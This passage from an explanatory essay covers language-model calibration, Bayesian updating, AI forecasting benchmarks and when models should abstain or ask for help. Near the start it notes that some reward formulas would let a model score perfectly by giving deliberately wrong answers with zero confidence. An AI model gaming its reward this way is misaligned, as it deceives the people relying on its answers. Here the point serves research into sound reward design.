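The last term is zero when q = p and otherwise lowers the reward, so the best policy is to report the true chance. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it can do this without misreporting its confidence. In the two-date example, answering 1912 with 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36. Giving the same answer with 100% confidence gives 0.20, and answering 1913 gives at most 0.16.

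Some reward formulas can encourage deliberate mistakes. A model rewarded only by negative squared error could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness does not reliably prevent this if the logarithmic score replaces the squared error. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, honestly reported as such, would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

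The table compares this reward with the alternatives. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right. The models did not train on the other question sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUC |
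|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty, since adding that request to the ordinarily trained model reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

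On unfamiliar question sets, the new reward halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still high, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the model could still express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. In a second experiment, on mathematics, they first showed the model 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar sets (0.18), but its accuracy there was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Both experiments used a single small model, so it is uncertain how much the largest models would benefit.

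Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible model is both accurate and well calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues report a fundamental conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. Both results can be true because the conflict concerns the adjustments made during training, where a step that improves accuracy can worsen calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues therefore train the two abilities separately, and they report better calibration than ordinary training with accuracy on a par.

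Other researchers have found practical obstacles to learning from such rewards. A model that nearly always states similar percentages gets little chance to learn that others would be rewarded more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first trains the model to use a wider range of percentages, which improved calibration and discrimination across 16 tests. Generating a percentage as text also adds random variation that makes calibration harder to learn, so *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) computes the confidence directly from the model instead.

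Engineers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If the reward is so large that abstaining scores better than attempting hard questions, the model may stop attempting them. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same question, so once every attempt is "I don't know", the model has nothing left to learn from.

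## Forming estimates from incomplete evidence

Cummings's first claim is that pattern-learning models cannot cope with a lack of information. Coping must mean giving each possibility a sensible probability and changing it by the right amount when evidence arrives, since even people can't recover the missing fact. Probability theory defines the right amount, so researchers can measure how far language models fall short of it.

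### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the chance of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

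Suppose 30% of rumours about factory closures are true, and a newspaper that is right 85% of the time reports that a certain factory will close. Out of 100 factories rumoured to be closing, 30 close, and the newspaper correctly reports 25.5 of those closures. The other 70 stay open, but the newspaper wrongly reports that 10.5 of them will close. The chance that this factory will close is therefore 25.5 / 36, or 71%. If the newspaper were right only 55% of the time, the chance would be 34%.

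Now suppose the reader doesn't know whether the newspaper is careful or careless, only that 65% of newspapers are careful. The report then has a 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 55% = 74.5% chance of being right, and the factory has a 56% chance of closing. The reader can still calculate an estimate, but it is less extreme than it would be if they knew the newspaper was careful.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

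Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models update their estimates in this way. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, then learned which one the traveller preferred. The traveller never explained the choice, so the model had to work out the preferences behind it. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

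For comparison, a program applied Bayes' rule exactly. It started by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then shifted probability towards the sets that fit each choice. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Most of the language models learned little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved most, from 45% to 58%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor using 30 rounds instead of five helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

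Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the exact program, including its wrong guesses, a method they call Bayesian teaching. They trained other copies on recommendations that were always right. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B and for people who played the same role for 48 of the simulated travellers. The last two columns show accuracy after the final round on tasks left out of the training, and dashes mark missing figures.

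| | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on right answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| People | 39% | 47% | – | – |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% | – | – |

The program's guesses, though sometimes wrong, taught better than answers that were always right because they reflected what the evidence supported. Nobody could know the traveller's preferences after one round, so a teacher that is always right demonstrates more certainty than the evidence justifies. The skill also carried over to web shopping, where there are too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian program to be practical.

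When the travellers were 500 real people, the original models did well from the start, because most people have predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights. But they still didn't improve over the rounds, while the trained models did. The trained models also beat the exact program, which did worse with people whose choices contradicted their stated preferences.

These results suggest that the original models' failure came from their training and is not inherent in learning from patterns. The models are now old, though, and the trained ones were small. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would benefit as much.

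### Coherent probabilities

Probability judgements are coherent if they obey the laws of probability when taken together. The simplest check is whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent but wrong. But incoherent judgements can't all be right, so testers can detect errors without knowing the correct answers.

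Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. In one check, they added the chance of rain to the chance of cold without rain, then subtracted the chance of rain or cold, which should give zero. The models' results deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, although the deviations were smaller for larger models.

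Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from psychology, in which a prior pulls every judgement towards 50%. If the three chances should be 20%, 10% and 30%, moving each a fifth of the way to 50% gives 26%, 18% and 34%. The check then gives 26% + 18% − 34% = 10% instead of zero. The sum-to-one check would miss this bias, because the 20% becomes 26% and its complement, 80%, becomes 74%, which still add up to 100%.

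In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) reduced incoherence in small models by training them further on text the models had generated themselves.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven much newer models on problems in which they had to infer a hidden fact. One is a harder version of the factory problem, with three sources that disagree and records of how often they were right in the past. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the chance that the factory will close, the chance that one newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careful or careless. The answers should satisfy the law of total probability:

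P(closes) = P(careful) · P(closes | careful) + P(careless) · P(closes | careless)

With the correct values, the right side is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

All seven models typically passed the sum-to-one check, with a median error of 0.02 or less. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the right side of the equation by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Other models did much worse when the evidence was given in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. On those problems, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was large enough to turn a 50% chance into 69%.

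Some of these gaps were random variation that disappeared when Potash reworded the question, but part of the inconsistency persisted in four of the models. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but engineers can still use the gap to flag doubtful answers. They can't tell from the gap alone which estimate to use. When the gap was large, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Haiku.

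Potash also included a small test of causal reasoning, which Cummings thinks learned models lack. In one problem, 59.8% of slowly charged batteries kept most of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. If they had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%. The models nearly always made this correction. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the uncorrected figure once in ten questions. However, the models were told that the production line was the only other factor, and establishing that is often the main difficulty in practice.

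Language models still depart from Bayes' rule in other ways. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, notes that changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions, even when the order carries no information.

### Forecasting real events

Questions about past events may only test a model's memory, because the answers could be in its training text. Forecasting avoids this problem. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their probabilities. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

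The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) applies the same principle in FutureEval, which includes tournaments for forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, each question was open to bots for only 90 minutes. Metaculus also hid the forecasts of its professional human forecasters so that bots couldn't copy them.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that they scored 80.3 on market questions, while the best AI entrant scored 75.8. The scale converts the Brier score so that always guessing 50% scores 50 and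 perfect foresight scores 100.

By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with web searches. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On questions drawn from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

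Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute has to estimate how those forecasters would do on today's questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates get less reliable over time. It plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

The market questions have a more serious weakness, because entrants receive the current market price with each one. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than that price by 11 August, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore rank near the top, so parity on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

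The Metaculus tournaments hide the Pros' forecasts and so give a cleaner comparison. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the combined forecast of ten Pros with that of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is:

score = 100 · ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots gave 70% and the Pros gave 85.5%, the score is −20. The table shows the average for each season.

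| | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring result is equivalent to the Pros giving 70.9% where the bots gave 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros still individually outscored every bot.

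Even a simple bot can outrank most of the public at forecasting, though not most of the committed forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, which ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the platform's Spring 2026 Cup. Most of those people answered few questions. Among the 54 who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also placed 33rd.

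### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a particular ship's passengers.

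Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot. He estimates that it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars for computing and data. Bots like his use general-purpose language models to read the news, analyse data and explain their forecasts. His bot beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, and was also leading a separate bot competition at the time.

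The win shows that a cheap system can outperform hundreds of human entrants on varied questions over a few months. Luck is unlikely to explain all three top-five places, particularly as an AI system had already come third in the spring. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest. This favours constant updating, which is much easier for a program than for a person. Shortly before the win, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author is a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen.

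The same forecaster thinks AI systems generally have worse judgement than people, but that this matters less than he once believed, because they can replace guesswork with research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) likewise argues that search may be the most important part of forecasting. If so, the systems succeed partly by finding missing information, which is sensible but not always possible. But the evidence on search is mixed. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran one language model with several search tools and with none, and the version without search was not clearly worse than the one with Metaculus's usual tool.

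### Whether forecasting tests judgement

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting as a test of "judgment under uncertainty". A critic could reply that the organisers have already done much of the judging by choosing a question worth asking, setting a deadline and defining what counts as a yes. A hospital manager, for example, has to notice that there is a question before estimating the answer.

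This is a good reason not to treat a forecasting score as a measure of judgement in general, but it doesn't show that the models cannot cope with missing information. Nobody has all the facts about an oil price three months ahead. Many of the questions also concern one-off events of the kind for which Knight doubted that anyone could assemble similar cases. The best systems' probabilities for these events are about as accurate as those of skilled people, so Cummings's first claim is wrong as a general statement.

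The critic has a stronger case about decisions, which depend on what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have since improved but still trail the best superforecasters.

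Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another. If voters turn to one party because the economy is already weakening, a crash may be more likely when that party wins, even if the party does nothing to cause it. This is the same problem as in the battery example, except that no table lists the other factor, which here is the weakening economy.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from FutureSearch spent five minutes estimating whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, and put the chance at 7%. It gave plausible reasons, including the number of viruses and the likely cost of cleaning indoor air, but nobody can score the forecast for another 14 years.

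## Choosing whether to act, abstain or ask

A forecaster only has to estimate a probability, but a doctor, a self-driving car or a chatbot also has to decide what to do. The best choice depends on how likely each possible mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Expected loss and Chow's rule

Decision theorists use a number called a loss to measure how bad each combination of an action and an outcome would be. An action's expected loss is the average of its losses, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

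In the earlier X-ray example, with a 15% chance of pneumonia, unnecessary antibiotics count as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 9:

expected loss of treating = 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

expected loss of not treating = 0.15 × 9 = 1.35

Treating has the lower expected loss.

Abstention adds another possible action. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the simplest rule for it while studying machines that read printed characters. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. A model with confidence p has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so its expected loss from answering is 1 − p. Answering is better than abstaining when:

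1 − p < c, which means p > 1 − c

If passing a case to a specialist is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, c is 0.2 and the model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%.

### How costs change the ranking of models

Chow's rule works as intended only if confidence matches accuracy. In the calibration example, model A doesn't meet this condition because it gets only 80% right at 0.9 confidence, although it gets 60% right at 0.6. Model B does meet it, with 70% right at a constant confidence of 0.7.

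Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.15, so the cut-off for answering is 0.85. Model A answers its 100 cases at 0.9 and gets 20 wrong, for a loss of 20. It abstains on the other 100, for a loss of 15. Its average loss is 0.175 per case, compared with 0.15 for Model B, which abstains on everything. Model A does worse because it is overconfident. It is right on only 80% of the cases it answers, so abstaining on them would have given a lower loss.

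When the penalty for abstaining is 0.25, the cut-off falls to 0.75 and model A makes the same choices as before. They are now correct, because answering with a 20% chance of error has an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than the penalty for abstaining. Model A loses 0.225 per case, while model B still abstains throughout and loses 0.25. The table also compares the models at other penalties and includes a version of model A with its 0.9 estimate corrected to 0.8.

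| Cost of abstaining | Cut-off | Model A | Model A, corrected | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 85% | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 65% | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Model A's poor calibration does harm only when the penalty for abstaining is between 0.1 and 0.2, because the cut-off for answering then falls between its true accuracy of 80% and its stated confidence of 90%. Its better discrimination helps when the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.4, because it can then answer the easier half and abstain on the rest. Outside those ranges the two models do equally well. With its calibration corrected, model A is never worse than model B.

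This also explains why the Brier score rewards both properties. Averaged over every cost from 0 to 1, a model's loss under Chow's rule is half its Brier score plus half its error rate, which gives 0.2525 for model A and 0.255 for model B. The Brier score in effect treats all costs as equally likely. A hospital that roughly knows its own costs should compare models at those costs instead.

### Who sets the costs

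A model's record of right and wrong answers doesn't determine c, so someone has to choose it. A hospital with few radiologists might reasonably set a higher penalty for passing them a scan than a well-staffed one would, and a patient might want a lower penalty than either. The same model, with the same estimates, would then answer different cases in each hospital.

The harm from an error may also vary from case to case. A misread scan can lead to a week of unnecessary tablets or an untreated cancer. The harm from abstaining depends on what happens next, as Cummings observed about cars that stop when they are uncertain and block the street. If a model refers too many cases to specialists, they fall behind and each further referral does more harm.

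Much of what people call judgement is weighing the consequences of acting, abstaining or asking. Smith's view that judgement requires ethical commitment is more persuasive here than it is for estimates, because calibration data can't settle how much a patient's anxiety matters compared with an hour of a doctor's time. But a doctor's own estimates can't settle that either, so this is no reason to think that a model's probabilities are the wrong input.

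### The value of more information

Getting more information before acting is often better than answering or abstaining. Its value is the expected loss from taking the best action now minus the expected loss from acting after the information arrives.

Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of people with pneumonia and 20% of people without it. Of 100 patients like the one in the example, 15 have pneumonia and 85 don't. The test is positive for 13.5 of the 15 and 17 of the 85. A positive result therefore raises the chance of pneumonia to 13.5 / 30.5, or 44%, and a negative one lowers it to 1.5 / 69.5, or 2%.

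Treatment is worthwhile only above 10%, so the doctor now treats only patients with a positive result. That means 17 unnecessary treatments and 1.5 missed cases:

expected loss with the test = (17 × 1 + 1.5 × 9) / 100 = 0.305

Without the test, the best choice was to treat everyone, with an expected loss of 0.85. The test reduces the expected loss by 0.545 per patient, so the doctor should order it if testing itself adds less loss than that.

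Information has no value if it can't change the decision. If the patient had started with a 60% chance of pneumonia, a negative result would have left a 16% chance, and the doctor would still have treated. The calculation also needs an estimate of how far a result could move the probability, which can't be worked out from the 15% alone.

### Whether language models abstain when unsure

Engineers can apply Chow's rule from outside a model by comparing its confidence with a cut-off. A chatbot that decides for itself whether to answer needs some internal equivalent.

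Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models on 1,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA. They first made each model choose an answer, and calculated its confidence from its temperature-scaled token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. The last column of the table shows the confidence at which a model was equally likely to abstain or answer.

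| | Right, no option to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Implied cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |

Abstention follows confidence at least partly, since the models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely it matched related material on Wikipedia.

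The abstentions were poorly targeted, though. When GPT-4o could abstain, its wrong answers fell by 22.9 percentage points and its right answers by 33.7. So it would have got roughly 40% of the declined questions wrong, compared with 36% if it had declined questions at random. By Chow's rule, those abstentions were worthwhile only if abstaining was less than about 40% as bad as making a mistake.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model responded to 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these when its activations were unchanged. The rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high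 confidence.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal signal and the model's behaviour changed with it. But they chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The signal they changed could therefore be partly a tendency to abstain, which would make the result less surprising.

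In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose an option that would pass the question to an all-knowing model. All four passed on more questions as the threshold rose. A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer a question it was 80% confident about at any threshold below 80%. But at that confidence, DeepSeek was as likely to pass the question on as to answer it at a threshold of 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%, so all four were too cautious at this level of confidence.

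These results show what the models can do under favourable conditions. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording of the threshold instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. A user who types an ordinary question does not tune the wording this way. The researchers also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions.

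### Contracts that can lose money

A model can act on its confidence consistently and still decide badly if the confidence is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine simulated contracts, each for a short piece of Python code. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so a contract was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before seeing the next contract.

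The researchers drew half the contracts from tasks that all the models could solve and half from tasks that none could. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

Most decisions were consistent with each model accepting contracts above some stated chance of success and declining those below it. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates, but those estimates were too high. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after a run of contracts in which it could complete only half the tasks.

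By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet became much more selective, which partly made up for its overconfidence, but its stated chances of success fell only a little and it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

The evidence that the models decide rationally is weaker than it sounds. Barkan and colleagues chose the cut-off that best fitted each model's own decisions, and let it vary with the profit so far. A model that accepts nearly everything will fit a low cut-off almost perfectly. The models also gave the percentage and the decision in the same reply, which makes it easier for the two to agree. The experiment shows that they are consistent at one fixed price, but not whether they stay consistent when the price changes.

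### When mistakes cost more

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They used the same scoring as Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses a stated penalty, λ. The best cut-off is λ / (1 + λ), which is Chow's rule with c = 1 / (1 + λ). The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the cut-off ranged from 9% to 99%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions, the models went on answering almost everything as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and their stated confidence barely changed. With penalties of 10 or more, their choices matched the best policy for their own stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

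Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence and the known penalty. The table shows average scores, adjusted for the size of the penalty, for five of the ten models at penalties of 10 or more.

| | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
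| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93.5% | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule improved every model's score, largely by making the models answer less often. Every score was still negative, while a program that abstained on every question would have scored 0. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence was the lowest, so the rule made it abstain on nearly every question. Wang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it, but the results on these questions only partly support that conclusion.

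The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA tests did decline to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. They included the full GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller or cheaper versions.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Three studies of abstention reach different conclusions, but their findings are mostly compatible because each experiment varied something different. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a model abstains more on questions where it is less confident, and concluded that confidence drives abstention. Barkan and colleagues showed that each model applies a fairly steady confidence cut-off when the stakes are fixed, and concluded that decisions are roughly rational. Wang and colleagues showed that the cut-off hardly moves when the stakes change, and concluded that decisions are not faithful to confidence. A model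 that answered whenever its confidence was above 40%, regardless of the stakes, would produce all three results.

The instructions differed too. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a confidence threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty and left them to work out the threshold. That calculation is easy for a model that can answer expert questions, so the difficulty probably lies in applying it without being told to. The studies also measured confidence differently. Token probabilities predicted abstention in the first study. Wang and colleagues used stated percentages, and acknowledge that token probabilities might agree better with the models' decisions.

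Stated percentages can also predict whether a model will stand by its answer better than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence, without mentioning abstention. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The AUC for stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

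Part of this gap could arise automatically. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 70%, that confidence would predict abstention perfectly, even if it were unrelated to whether the model's answers were correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason at length, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but did no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly measure how willing the model is to commit to its answer.

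The case is weaker for the four reasoning models. Their stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons, but token probabilities at the end of a long chain of reasoning are a poor guide to the evidence behind it. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons that had both measures.

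If a model's percentages and decisions reflect the same readiness to act, they can be consistent with each other and the model can still lose money, as in the contracts experiment. A developer who knows what mistakes cost should therefore probably correct the model's confidence against marked answers, then apply a cut-off set in separate software. Wang and colleagues did not make that correction, which may be why their rule still lost points.

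These findings qualify Cummings's second claim, that the models cannot work out whether their estimates are good enough to use. The models tested had a signal of how reliable their estimates were, and it influenced what they did. But they mostly lacked a way to adjust to how good an estimate needs to be, which depends on the consequences of being wrong.

### Asking for help

When a request is ambiguous, a model can often find out what the person means by asking one question. Suppose someone tells an assistant to book a flight to San José, and the assistant puts a 70% chance on the city in Costa Rica and 30% on the one in California. If a wrong ticket costs $400, booking the more likely flight has an expected loss of $120, while asking takes a few seconds. If the person wanted a weather forecast instead, a mistake would do so little harm that answering straight away might be better. The ambiguity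 is the same in both cases, so a good rule for when to ask can't depend on confidence alone.

Robotics researchers worked on this problem early, because a robot's mistakes can be hard to undo. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step. In the paper's example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave without saying that they mean the plastic one. The language model gives a probability to each of several possible steps, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of plausible steps. The robot acts if the set contains only one step and asks the person if it contains several.

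For example, the model might give the plastic bowl 55%, the metal bowl 40% and some other step 5%. With a cut-off of 20%, both bowls stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "plastic", the model might give that bowl 95%, and the robot would go ahead.

The user chooses how often the robot should succeed, including when it gets help, and the system tries to reach that rate with as few questions as possible. This is easier than specifying how bad each mistake would be, but it means that heating the wrong plastic bowl counts the same as putting metal in a microwave. The usual limits of conformal prediction also apply, and a poor planner can meet the target only by asking constantly.

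A successor, *LBAP* (2024), tries to reduce unnecessary questions by also considering which steps are feasible, because a language model's confidence in a plan may not match the robot's chance of carrying it out. Suppose the model's confidence is 55% for the plastic bowl and 45% for the alternative, and the robot's other information puts their feasibility at 90% and 10%. Multiplying each pair and rescaling gives the plastic bowl 92%, so there may be no need to ask. The robot gets this extra information with little effort, by checking the kitchen before it interrupts a person.

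The problem is harder for chatbots, because nobody gives them a short list of possible actions and they first have to notice that something is missing. The abstention experiments barely test this, since every question that Kumaran and colleagues used had an answer among the options, and the programming contracts came with full instructions. Wang and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test in which reasoning models failed on unanswerable questions, as a sign of a general tendency to answer regardless. Besides recognising that a question is unanswerable, a useful assistant must work out which missing fact would settle the matter and whether the user is likely to know it.

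Timing also matters in long tasks, where a model can ask at any point. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models real software faults to fix, with up to 70 actions per fault, and after every action asked them to estimate their chance of success. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned at length were no better at predicting their success than those that did not.

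For the Sonnet models, discrimination improved over the first few actions and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they failed. A rule to ask for help when confidence is low would therefore work best shortly after the start. Later, the model would be less likely to ask, even though its confidence had become a worse predictor of whether it needed help.

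## Diagnostic classifiers that pass uncertain cases to doctors

A hospital that uses a model to read scans can easily pass uncertain cases to doctors, because it already employs people who can read scans. For each scan or patient record, the model computes a probability of disease and a score for how uncertain that probability is. Software compares the uncertainty score with a threshold that engineers chose using past cases, and sends the case to a doctor if the score is above the threshold; otherwise, the hospital uses the model's answer.

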